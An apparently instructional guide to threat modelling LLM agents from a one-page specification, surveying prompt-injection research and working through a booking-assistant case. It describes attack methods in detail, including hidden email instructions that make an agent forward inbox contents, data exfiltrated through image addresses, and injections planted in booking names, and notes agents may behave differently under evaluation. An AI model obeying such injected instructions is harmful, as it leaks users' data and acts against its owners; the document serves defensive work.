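# Threat modelling LLM agents before deployment from a one-page specification

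## LLM agents, and what a threat model is for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text and generates text in response to its input. An LLM agent is a system in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, usually in a loop. It might search a mailbox, edit a file, move a reservation or pay an invoice. A threat model is a reasoned account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what accident could cause it, and what the system's owners will do about it. Security engineers wrote threat models long before LLM agents existed, but agents are harder to threat model in one respect, because just reading a piece of text can change what an agent does.

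A team can do much of this work before deploying the agent. It can write a one-page specification that lists the agent's owner, purpose, tools, data sources and permitted interactions, then use it to work out how an outsider could make the agent cause harm. How much the team can work out from one page depends on how agents work and how effective the known defences are.

### The agent loop

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe the loop that runs the agents they built at Google DeepMind. Software runs the model on all the text accumulated so far and looks in the output for a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. The software executes the call, appends the result to the accumulated text and runs the model again, until the task ends or a budget runs out.

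For example, when a personal assistant connected to a booking platform starts work, the accumulated text contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, such as to deal with today's messages. The model outputs a call to the function that lists messages, and the software fetches them and adds them to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and outputs a call that changes a reservation, and the cycle repeats.

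In an LLM agent, the model only produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, so a fixed rule in the harness can block a tool call whatever the model has produced. But everything a tool returns is added to the same text as the instructions, and the model's next output depends on all of it.

Tools are the outside services and functions through which the agent acts. The model chooses among them partly by their descriptions, so a deceptive description on a third party's tool can steer it towards a harmful function. Retrieved data is whatever the software looks up, such as documents, web pages or customer records. Memory carries facts from one session to the next, including any falsehoods an attacker has planted. Google's *Focus on Agents*, which maps an agent's parts and their risks, includes a similar delayed attack in which a rule hidden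 in a calendar invitation has no effect until the user says an unrelated word, and then the agent opens the front door.

### Assets, trust boundaries and prompt injection

An asset is anything whose disclosure, alteration or loss would do harm. For the booking assistant, the guests' telephone numbers are an asset. The calendar is also an asset, because a false cancellation costs money even if no data leaks.

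A trust boundary is a line that data or commands cross when they pass between parties or components that deserve different levels of trust. A guest's message crosses one when it enters the assistant's accumulated text, because anyone with an account on the platform can write such a message, but only the owner should be able to order a refund.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, as when a customer persuades a shop's assistant to ignore the shop's refund rules. Security researchers often call a user's attempt to get round a model's safeguards a jailbreak, and the two terms overlap. Prompt injection is indirect when it arrives through content that the agent reads on someone else's behalf. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of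 large AI developers, describes an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions make the user's email agent gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The user did not ask for this and may never notice it.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they do not separate instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, and programmers can prevent it by sending data and commands separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the usual remedies for prompt injection try to impose this separation on a technology that has none. The agency prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into acting on their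 behalf. The Record, a news site, quoted the post's description of prompt injection as a "residual risk", which organisations need to manage in how they design, build and operate systems because no product will remove it.

### Why reviewers assume that some injections will succeed

Developers have tried careful prompts, further training and separate detectors, and many of these defences looked good when their inventors tested them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that the tests were too easy. Most replayed a fixed set of known attack texts, or ran generic search methods on small budgets, whereas a real attacker watches an attempt fail and tries something else. So the researchers took twelve published defences and attacked each with a method fitted to it. They drew on four families of method:

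- gradient methods, which use the model's internal workings to adjust the attack text;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it for progress;
- search, in which a model proposes variations on the most promising attacks and the best survive;
- people, over 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

Attacks got past all twelve defences, and most of the defences failed against more than 90% of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from trusted instructions, let through about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through over 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through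 71%. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded every time.

Those rates cannot be applied to a particular deployment. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, setting aside the resources required. They assumed ample computing power and, against the detectors, gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. Two of the twelve defences also deal mainly with jailbreaks. But in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also bypassed eight defences built for agents, with a success rate above 50% against each.

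Newer models resist attacks better, at least when the attackers are people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they needed. If attempts were independent, which is not quite true, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

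By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. They built 100 scenarios in which a model works on one task while the last tool result contains a planted instruction to call an unrelated tool. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams, shared notes and scores and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over all 320. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted them in 1%. Argon had resisted weaker attacking models in all or nearly all scenarios, so a good score depends partly on how strong the attacker is.

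The 66% figure may not carry over to deployed systems, because the researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its models, and the planted goals were harmless, so they looked less like an attack. In a smaller test with those outside defences on, using a different attacker and an older Gemini model, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 32,000 injections that real people planted on live websites visited by a deployed browser agent. In tests on 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When an attacking program could rewrite failed injections, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against the most resistant of seven models and 95% against the least. Attacks that required the agent to change something,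 rather than give a false answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against the most resistant model. Asking the model to detect attacks is not much of a remedy, because in about three quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test.

Most opportunistic attacks fail on a good model, but a patient attacker who can observe the results often succeeds. Controls outside the model may work better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates one such control, Progent, and reports average attack success of 4.2% under a standard attack and 2.6% under an adaptive one. The test used a single hand-written attack template over three runs, and the researchers call the contrast with other defences "suggestive, not conclusive". The Frontier Model Forum also points to CaMeL, a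 design that turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

A reviewer therefore does better to assume that some injected instruction will reach the model, that the model will sometimes act on it, and that the harm will then depend on what the harness allows.

### The four questions

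Ordinary threat modelling already has a place for that supposition. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the work to four questions:

1. What is the team working on?
2. What could go wrong with it?
3. What will the team do about that?
4. Did the team do a good job?

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens the last question to whether the job was "good enough". It defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns. Reviewers therefore work from a description of the system, and can easily miss a threat that depends on something the description leaves out.

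The specification is an attempt to answer the first question. In Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for software developers, that answer consists of a written description of the use case and a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. One page can supply the description and most of what a team needs to start the diagram. The specification may still be wrong about the agent, because it records what the team believes.

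The one-page specification makes the second question concrete. For example, if the booking assistant reads guests' messages and can issue refunds, could a message lead to a refund? The question also covers accidents that involve no attacker, such as Google's example of an agent that discloses private data by emailing the wrong "Mike". The third question is what to change in the agent or its surroundings, and the fourth is whether those changes work.

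### What a review can change, and what it cannot yet see

Tools, credentials and network access are usually the easiest things to change before deployment, because nobody depends on the agent yet. Removing its power to send email, swapping an administrator's password for a read-only key or blocking outbound connections may take a few lines of configuration, and each of these limits the harm whatever the model does. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a prompt injection that does little inside a tightly confined agent could expose data or alter systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials.

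The brief also describes a quick test that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The email attack described earlier needs all three. Removing any one of them, for instance by allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients, closes that route or makes it much narrower. It also makes the agent less useful, as the Forum concedes, and an assistant that cannot write to new people may not be worth having. The test does not cover every harm, since an injected message could make the agent cancel a reservation without any private data leaving the system.

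Other things can be observed only once the agent runs, such as which messages strangers send, how the model combines its tools over a long task, and whether a busy user reads an approval request before clicking through it. Testing before launch helps, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that agents can respond differently to identical prompts and may behave differently under evaluation, and that existing tests only partly reproduce real conditions.

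### What the joint guidance of May 2026 asks for

The Directorate wrote that guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also consider whether the task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may carry less risk.

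For organisations that go ahead, the agencies recommend threat modelling at the planning stage, using up-to-date catalogues of agent risks. They also recommend policies that settle who is legally accountable and who owns the risks, and a tested procedure for detecting and containing a compromised agent. An appendix lists prerequisites. Each role gets the minimum access it needs, credentials expire when the job is complete, and the system runs in a sandbox (an environment closed off from everything else) with encryption and rate limits. Owners should admit only components they fully understand and whose risks they accept. Designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Deployment then proceeds in phases, and the agent gets wider access and more autonomy only as continuing evaluation supports them.

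The agencies' advice is general, and they illustrate it more with invented scenarios than with measurements of what works. Taken literally, the limit to non-sensitive tasks would rule out many assistants that handle a person's mail or bookings. The agencies also don't prescribe a particular document to start threat modelling from, so using a one-page specification is compatible with their advice, though they don't ask for one.

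One of their scenarios shows what a reviewer could and could not have caught from a one-page specification. For convenience, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates the agent's permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges and approves payments that look legitimate in the logs. A reviewer could have questioned the broad access at deployment, but not the other agents' reliance, which developed later.

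## Writing the one-page specification

A reviewer could have questioned the procurement agent's broad access only if somebody had written it down. The specification does this in five fields: owner, purpose, tools, data sources and permitted interactions. No standards body appears to have published a format for such a page, so each team must decide how much detail to give. An entry is precise enough if a colleague who has never seen the agent could use it to decide whether the agent may take a particular action.

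The booking assistant comes from a case study in *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which presents a threat-modelling method for agents. In the case study, a solo developer runs a small online booking platform and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on their own workstation. The developer sends it instructions over the messaging app Telegram, for example to check the latest sign-ups or to deploy a fix to the staging server, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The agent also reads and answers customer support messages through an email plugin. The scenario is realistic but hypothetical, and the researchers built it from OpenClaw's documented features and default settings.

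### Owner and purpose

The owner is the person responsible for the agent. The entry should name a person, or a role that one person holds, and say who can switch the agent off when the owner is away. Reviewers need to know who can accept a risk on the organisation's behalf, and who will act if something goes wrong at night. "Engineering" is a weak entry, because everyone in engineering may assume someone else is responsible. "The head of support; the on-call engineer can also switch it off" is usable.

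Large companies already have trouble with this. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies that were deploying agents widely. Practitioners feared agents that would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. They also said that a company's agents usually run with the permissions of whoever created them. One interviewee in healthcare gave the example of an employee with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then get at the records through the agent. So if the agent uses a person's account, the owner entry should include that person's name.

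The purpose entry lists the agent's tasks in two or three sentences, along with any related task it must not do. Reviewers compare this entry with the agent's tools to find access it doesn't need. For example, if the entry reads "Answers customers' questions about existing bookings; never issues refunds", a reviewer who finds the payment system among the tools can ask why the agent needs it. "Productivity assistant" is too vague for this check, since almost any tool could make someone more productive.

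A narrow purpose is better than a broad one written to avoid later revisions, because a broad purpose justifies broad access. The team can revise the page when it gives the agent a new task.

### Tools

For each tool, the team should write what it does, what it acts on and what limits it. Reviewers need these details to judge how much harm an injected instruction could do. "Email access" is too vague because it could mean reading one folder or sending messages to anyone. "Reads the support inbox; sends only to existing customers" is specific enough for reviewers to ask who can write to that inbox and what stops the agent from sending elsewhere.

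Any limit stated in the specification has to be one that the system enforces. "Sends only to existing customers" is true if software outside the model checks each recipient against the customer list. If the limit is only a line in the agent's instructions, the accurate entry is "can send to any address; has instructions to write only to customers".

The specification also needs to list read and write access separately. "Database access" covers both an agent that looks up a booking and one that can cancel every booking on the platform. In an example from Van hamme and colleagues that involves no attacker, a developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels paid bookings as well. A reviewer who read "can change any record in the production database" in the specification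 could have asked whether the assistant should have that access.

Copying the tool names from the agent's configuration is risky. The configuration in the case study lists a shell (which runs typed commands on the computer), a browser, and file, messaging and memory tools. It doesn't list a database tool, but the assistant can read and change the production database by running a database program through the shell. The specification should therefore list what a shell can reach, which is often nearly everything on the machine.

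Elsayed and Jones's interviewees also wanted documentation to include evidence of least privilege, which means that the agent has only the access its task requires and hasn't inherited a person's broader rights. One page has little room for evidence, but it can fit a few words justifying each of the most powerful tools. If the team can't think of a justification for a tool, it should probably remove that tool.

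### Data sources

For each source the agent reads, the entry should say what sensitive material it contains and who can put text into it. Reviewers need this to work out what could leak and where an indirect prompt injection could enter. "Customer data" is too vague for either purpose. Usable entries would be "Production database: every customer's contact details, bookings and invoices. Support inbox: messages and attachments from anyone who knows the address."

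It is easy to leave out data that the agent can reach but isn't expected to use. The assistant's workspace, the folder in which it works, contains the platform's source code, its deployment scripts, and a settings file with the production database's login details and the keys to several outside services. The assistant may never need to open the settings file, but it can, so the file belongs in the specification.

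If the agent has a browser, web pages belong there too. They contain nothing secret, but anyone can write one. Memory also belongs there, because an attacker may have tampered with it.

Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets in this deployment. A careful data sources entry would reveal four of them: the credentials, the workspace files, the database, and the conversation history and memory. Reviewers have to look at the other fields to find the remaining three, which are the messaging accounts, the agent software and the platform's customers. The customers count as an asset because an attacker who controls the assistant could message them in the developer's name and trick them into giving up their passwords.

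### Permitted interactions

This field covers the people, organisations and other agents that the agent exchanges messages with. It should say which of them may give the agent instructions, which only send messages for it to handle, and what the agent may send to each.

"Customers and staff" is a weak entry because it treats both groups the same. A usable entry would be "Takes instructions only from the developer, over Telegram. Reads and answers customers' support email but does not take instructions from it. Contacts no other agents." A model can't reliably keep to that distinction, but reviewers can still use the entry to test whether a customer's email can trigger an action that only the developer should be able to order.

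More people can often contact an agent than are permitted to. The developer in the case study uses Telegram to give the assistant instructions, but Van hamme and colleagues treat Telegram, like email, as a channel that outsiders can reach. If the team isn't sure that it has closed a channel to outsiders, it should say so in the specification.

Other agents are harder to describe in a line. Elsayed and Jones quote a practitioner who worried about a company's agent dealing with a third party's agent, which might have access to a fourth or fifth party nobody had authorised. The specification can name only the agent's direct contacts. For the rest, the interviewees wanted a separate map of connections showing what an agent can reach indirectly.

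### A complete specification for the booking assistant

The specification below is a reconstruction. Van hamme and colleagues describe the deployment in their own format, and the developer in their scenario did not write a one-page specification.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The developer, who set up the assistant, runs it on their own workstation and is the only person who can switch it off. |
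| Purpose | Helps to run the booking platform: checks sign-ups, investigates customers' errors, updates booking records on request, deploys fixes to the staging server and answers support email. |
| Tools | Shell: runs any command on the workstation, including commands that read or change the production database. |
| | Browser: opens and operates websites. |
| | Files: reads, writes and edits files. |
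| | Messaging: sends Telegram messages and email to any recipient. |
| | Memory: searches and retrieves notes from earlier sessions. |
| Data sources | Production database: all customer details, bookings and invoices. The website, the payment software and the reporting dashboard use the same database. |
| | Workspace: source code, deployment scripts, and a file with the database login and keys to outside services. |
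| | Support inbox: email and attachments from anyone who writes to the address. |
| | Web pages: anything the browser opens, whoever wrote it. |
| | Memory and conversation history. |
| Permitted interactions | Developer: gives instructions and receives answers over Telegram. Strangers may also be able to reach this channel. |
| | Customers: write to the support address and receive replies by email. They may not give the assistant instructions. |
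| | Other agents: none. |

Most of this comes directly from the case study, but a few entries are inferences. The developer works alone, so presumably nobody else can switch the assistant off. The messaging tool can presumably write to anyone, because the researchers advise adding a list of approved recipients. The researchers don't state the rule that customers may not give instructions, but a sensible developer would intend it.

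Two of the entries conflict. The assistant is supposed to email only customers who have written in, but its messaging tool can send to any recipient. The developer should decide whether to restrict the tool or accept the risk for the sake of convenience.

The case study also gives some facts that don't belong in any of the five fields. The assistant runs on Anthropic's Claude model, its sandbox is off, and it carries out tool calls without asking for confirmation.

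### From model cards to agent cards

Short structured forms for describing AI systems are older than LLM agents. A model card describes a trained model, including its purpose, design and training data, and a datasheet describes a dataset. Neither has an obvious place to list the tools, such as a mailbox or a shell, that someone later connects to the model.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed an agent card to fill this gap. Each agent would carry an identifier so that anyone dealing with it could tell it was an agent. The card would be attached to the identifier and give further information. Its readers would mostly be outsiders. The provider of an online tool could refuse requests from agents that did not meet its security standards, and a regulator with reports of a financial scam could use the card to find the company running the agent.

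Chan and colleagues suggested three groups of entries. Those on the underlying system include test results and previous incidents. Those on the actors include the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computing power. Those on the specific instance include the agent's goal, tools, permissions and intended sector, and are closest to the one-page specification. Chan and colleagues separated the instance from the system because two agents built on the same system can have different tools and instructions, and so pose different risks.

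Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) then filled in cards for 67 real agents in *The AI Agent Index*, which covers products as of the end of 2024. They used 33 fields per agent and asked the developers to correct the drafts. Developers had published plenty about what their agents could do, and 70% had released documentation, but only 19% had published a safety policy and 9% had reported any external safety testing.

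A later edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more depth. It describes 30 widely used agents in 45 fields each, 16 of them new. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

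These findings describe what companies publish, and some may keep better documents private. Still, a team that buys an agent shouldn't expect to copy its specification from the vendor. For 21 of the 30 agents, for instance, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people they were dealing with an AI. A team would want to know that default when writing the permitted interactions.

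Some of the missing information doesn't exist until the customer sets the agent up. Staufer and colleagues' sample card for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lists "File system, bash commands, MCP" as both what the agent can observe and what it can act on (bash is a shell, and MCP is a standard way to connect agents to tools). That is accurate for the product, but only the team that installs it knows which files and tools are involved. They also describe agents built on business platforms as a joint product of the platform provider and the customer, because the provider can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

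Elsayed and Jones interviewed people who would use such cards inside companies. The interviewees wanted something like a food nutrition label, with standard entries for the owner or deployer, developer, risk assessment, interacting entities, inputs and outputs, direct abilities, expected behaviours, autonomy level and evidence of least privilege.

This evidence is useful but thin. The paper also reports a survey of 370 executives, but the results given concern human oversight, automatic safeguards and audit trails, so only the ten interviews support the card's particular fields. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend that governance platforms generate the cards. They did not test whether reviewers find more problems with a card than without one.

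The table shows where each list overlaps with the five fields, with the remaining subjects in the last two rows.

| Subject | Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Casper and colleagues, 33 fields | Staufer and colleagues, 45 fields | Elsayed and Jones, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | User, developers, compute provider | Developer's name, type and country | Developer, legal entity, parent company | Owner or deployer, developer |
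| Purpose | Goal the user sets and goal the agent appears to pursue; sector | Intended uses | Advertised use | Expected behaviours |
| Tools | Tools and services; permissions | Action space and tools | Action space, including tools that can write | Direct abilities; evidence of least privilege |
| Data sources | No separate entry | Observation space | Observation space | Inputs |
| Permitted interactions | People the agent has dealt with; whether another agent created it | Links to other systems; restrictions on customers and use | How the agent identifies itself; links to other systems; conduct on the web | Interacting entities |
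| Oversight and autonomy | Degree and ease of human oversight | Monitoring and shutdown | Autonomy level, approvals, emergency stop | Autonomy level |
| Testing and risk | Evaluations, past incidents | Safety evaluations, outside testing | Evaluations, outside testing, known incidents | Risk assessment |

All four lists cover purpose and tools in some form. They differ most on interactions. The Index editions mainly record which systems a product can connect to, while Chan and colleagues include the people an agent has already dealt with. A reviewer looking for prompt injection needs to know whose instructions the agent may follow, but none of the lists has an entry for this. All four also cover human oversight and some kind of testing or risk assessment, but the one-page specification has no field for either.

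*Policy Cards* (2025) criticises this family of documents more broadly for describing how a system was built or tested without setting binding rules for how it must behave in use. It proposes a machine-readable file that specifies those rules and the evidence that must accompany the agent's decisions. The one-page specification falls between the two. Its entries for tools and data sources are descriptions, while those for purpose and permitted interactions are closer to rules, but they do not bind the agent until somebody builds the controls that enforce them.

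### The other kind of Agent Card

Engineers may know the term "Agent Card" from the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets agents find one another and hand over tasks, but that card is a different document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a structured file at a fixed web address, which other software reads to learn what an agent can do, how to log in to it and where to send it work. The book's example, for a data analysis agent, gives the agent's name, web address, version and accepted login methods, and a list of skills, such as computing statistics, with sample requests for each.

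A card like that describes the agent's services so that a caller can decide whether it can do a job. The specification is for colleagues who must decide whether to deploy the agent, so it describes what the agent could damage. For example, an agent that offers only "statistical analysis" on its A2A card might have the login to a production database, and its team should say so in the specification. The team should also keep the specification private, because an attacker could use it to learn where the valuable data is and which tools can reach it.

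A reviewer can still use an A2A card as a source for the permitted interactions, since an agent that has one may receive tasks from other agents. Few products need one so far. Staufer and colleagues found A2A support in 6 of their 30 agents, all business platforms. A reviewer shouldn't take another agent's card on trust, because whoever runs that agent writes the card and can lie.

### One page or a longer form

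The main argument for a one-page specification is that somebody will write it. Seven researchers worked on the 2025 Index, with a second person checking every entry, but they couldn't fill about a sixth of the fields. The companies then had four weeks to correct the drafts and made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. This suggests that few people volunteer to fill in 45 fields, though a team knows far more about its own agent than outside researchers do and might finish a long form.

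In the 2025 Index, the completed fields of a 45-field card average 14 words each, which comes to roughly 520 words per agent, or about a page. The five-field form may therefore not save much writing, but it saves the effort of finding answers to dozens of separate questions and leaves room to describe a tool in a full sentence.

Short pages are also easier to compare. Nearly all of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees agreed that a company must begin with an inventory of its agents, and some companies have thousands. If every page had the same five fields, a security team could pick out each agent that reads outside email and can also run shell commands. Longer forms would work too if people completed them consistently.

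Elsayed and Jones write that executives use a card to see who owns an agent and how risky it is, while builders and security staff need more detailed technical information to set controls. One page can therefore be enough for executives but too little for security staff.

Van hamme and colleagues ask for much more than a page. Their method starts with architecture documents, source code, configuration files and any existing security documentation. The extra material matters in their case study, where turning on OpenClaw's sandbox would contain shell commands but leave the browser and the messaging tool running outside it. A developer filling in five fields might well not know this, and a reviewer could not guess it.

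Forms can be even longer in specialised fields. *AGENT-O* (2026), a design for agent cards in healthcare, draws on separate formal vocabularies for the origin of data, permission to use it, medical records and software licences. A hospital may need all of these before it uses an agent in patient care, but they would be excessive for an agent that books meeting rooms.

A longer form also makes it easier to see what a team doesn't know. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found nothing on a subject, and "None" only when they had confirmed that the thing did not exist. A short page doesn't show which subjects nobody thought about. Teams can make a similar distinction in the five fields by writing "none" or "unknown" where either applies. An entry such as "Other agents: unknown" is uncomfortable to write and will probably prompt somebody to find out.

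People can treat a form of any length as a formality. Casper and colleagues worried that developers might respond to an index like theirs by disclosing selectively or with little care, which is partly why they did not score the companies. A team that fills in the page only because it must do so to launch has a similar incentive to write "email access" without further detail. A shorter form makes such an answer quicker to write, but also quicker for a reviewer to notice.

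Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of threat models made from one page with those made from full documentation, so we don't know how many threats a team misses by starting with one page. Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of information should grow with the risk of the activity. It therefore seems reasonable to write a one-page specification for every agent and ask for more if the page shows that the agent is risky. The booking assistant has a shell, a production database and an inbox that anyone can write to, so its reviewers should also ask for the configuration files.

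## From the specification to a diagram and a list of attack paths

According to the booking assistant's specification, anyone can write to its support inbox and its shell can change the production database. A reviewer still has to work out whether a stranger's email could lead the assistant to change the database. It helps to turn the specification into a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores and outside parties, the flows between them, and the trust boundaries. From the diagram, the reviewer can list the attack paths, which are feasible chains from an input an attacker can influence to an action that harms an asset.

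### The procedure

Van hamme and colleagues start from each harm and work back to the ways an attacker could cause it, using the system's full documentation. The steps below adapt their method to a single page and add a framing from UT Austin teaching slides, in which every attack consists of an untrusted source and a dangerous "sink", such as a shell or a network connection. The slides credit this framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

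1. Mark each data source and permitted interaction with who can write to it.
2. Mark each tool with what it reads, what it changes and what it can send outside.
3. Draw the data flow diagram and add the trust boundaries.
4. Pair every input that an outsider can influence with every harmful action the tools allow.
5. Strike out the pairs that can't happen in this deployment, and write down why.
6. Pair each harmful action with an honest mistake by the model, and again strike out the impossible ones.

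The reason for striking out a pair should be a fact about the software, such as "the agent has no tool that can send email". "The model would notice" isn't good enough, because a malicious email may read like an ordinary customer's request. OpenAI's post reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering. If the reasons are written down, the team can see which pairs to restore when somebody adds an email tool.

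### Who can write to what

Step 1 gives the booking assistant six inputs that an outsider could influence.

| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Support inbox | Anyone who knows the address |
| Telegram | The developer, and possibly strangers |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site or can post on it |
| Production database | Customers, through the sign-up and booking forms |
| Workspace files | The developer and the assistant, which might save an outsider's attachment there |
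| Memory | The assistant, which might record something an outsider wrote |

Customers presumably type their own names into the booking form, and the assistant reads those names from the database when it looks up a booking. Somebody could therefore make a booking under a name that contains instructions. This attack path is easy to miss because reviewers think of the database as the thing to protect.

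The specification may leave out some inputs. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, also covers ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on skills. If the developer installed a skill from there, it would be a seventh way in, controlled by the skill's author.

### What each tool can change and send

Marking this assistant's tools is quick because the shell can do nearly everything. It can read and change the files on the workstation and the records in the database, and it can send data to any internet address. The file tools read and change files but send nothing. The messaging tool sends data, and the browser can do some reading, changing and sending.

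Van hamme and colleagues count memory among the things the assistant can write to. A hasty reviewer might miss this because the memory tool only searches and retrieves notes, but the shell or the file tools could presumably change them.

The assistant has six outward channels:

- a web request from the shell;
- a web address, with stolen data in it, that the browser opens;
- an email;
- a Telegram message to someone other than the developer;
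- an image in the assistant's reply to the developer;
- a link in that reply.

The last two don't depend on any tool in the specification. An injected instruction can make the assistant put customer records into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the reply arrives, the developer's Telegram app fetches the image automatically, and the request delivers the records to the attacker. A link works the same way, but the developer has to click it. Google therefore treats the display of an agent's output as a separate security boundary.

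### The data flow diagram

In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway passes messages between the outside channels, the model and the tools. The diagram below is a simplified reconstruction from Van hamme and colleagues' description, with the website added. The dotted lines are trust boundaries.

```
OUTSIDE PARTIES          :  WORKSTATION                  :  REMOTE SYSTEMS
                         :                               :
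Developer <-- Telegram --:--> Gateway <------------------:--> Claude model
Strangers <-- Telegram --:-->    |                       :
Customers <-- email -----:-->    |                       :
Web pages <-- browser ---:-->    |                       :
                         :       |                       :
                         :    Shell and file tools <-----:--> Any internet address
                         :       |                 <-----:--> Production database
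                         :       |                       :         ^
                         :    Workspace files, memory    :      Website <-- Customers
```

Customers appear twice in the diagram, once with an arrow into the gateway and once with an arrow through the website into the database. The developer and any strangers send messages through the same channel, so only a check on who sent each message would distinguish the developer's instructions from an attack.

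If the developer turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, it would add a boundary around only the shell and file tools. This is much easier to see in the diagram than in the specification.

### Multiplying out the pairs

Van hamme and colleagues derived nine harmful outcomes for this deployment, which can serve as the harmful actions in step 4. Six inputs and nine actions make 54 pairs. Step 6 adds nine more, one for each action that the model might take by mistake. The table shows how many of the 63 remain.

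| Harmful action | What would carry it out | Pairs with an outsider's input | Pair with a model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks the keys to outside services | Any outward channel | 6 | 1 |
| Leaks source code or other secrets | Any outward channel | 6 | 1 |
| Leaks customers' details and bookings | Any outward channel | 6 | 1 |
| Sends messages the developer did not authorise | Messaging | 6 | 1 |
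| Tricks customers into giving up their passwords | Messaging | 6 | 0 |
| Stores false notes in memory | Shell, files | 5 | 1 |
| Overloads the database | Shell | 6 | 1 |
| Weakens the assistant's own security settings | Shell, files | 6 | 1 |
| Corrupts booking or invoice records | Shell | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | 53 of 54 | 8 of 9 |

Only one of the attacker's pairs is redundant and can be left off the list. A false note in memory could make the assistant write another false note, but an outsider must already have planted the first one through some other input.

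The survival rate is high because everything the assistant reads joins the same accumulated text, and the model can then call any tool. In most other systems, such a high rate would be suspicious. It also suggests putting the controls on actions, since a control on an action works whichever input the attack came from. Filtering the support inbox would at best weaken nine pairs, and the same nine actions would remain available through web pages.

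Some facts would rule out a whole group of pairs at once. If the developer confirmed that the assistant ignores every Telegram account but their own, nine pairs could be removed. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest giving the assistant a read-only database login. This would probably rule out model errors in the bottom row, but the six attacker pairs would remain because the settings file in the workspace contains the production login, and an injected instruction could tell the assistant to use it. Ruling them out would also require the developer to remove or replace the login in that file. With read-only access, the assistant could no longer update booking records on request, which is one of its stated tasks.

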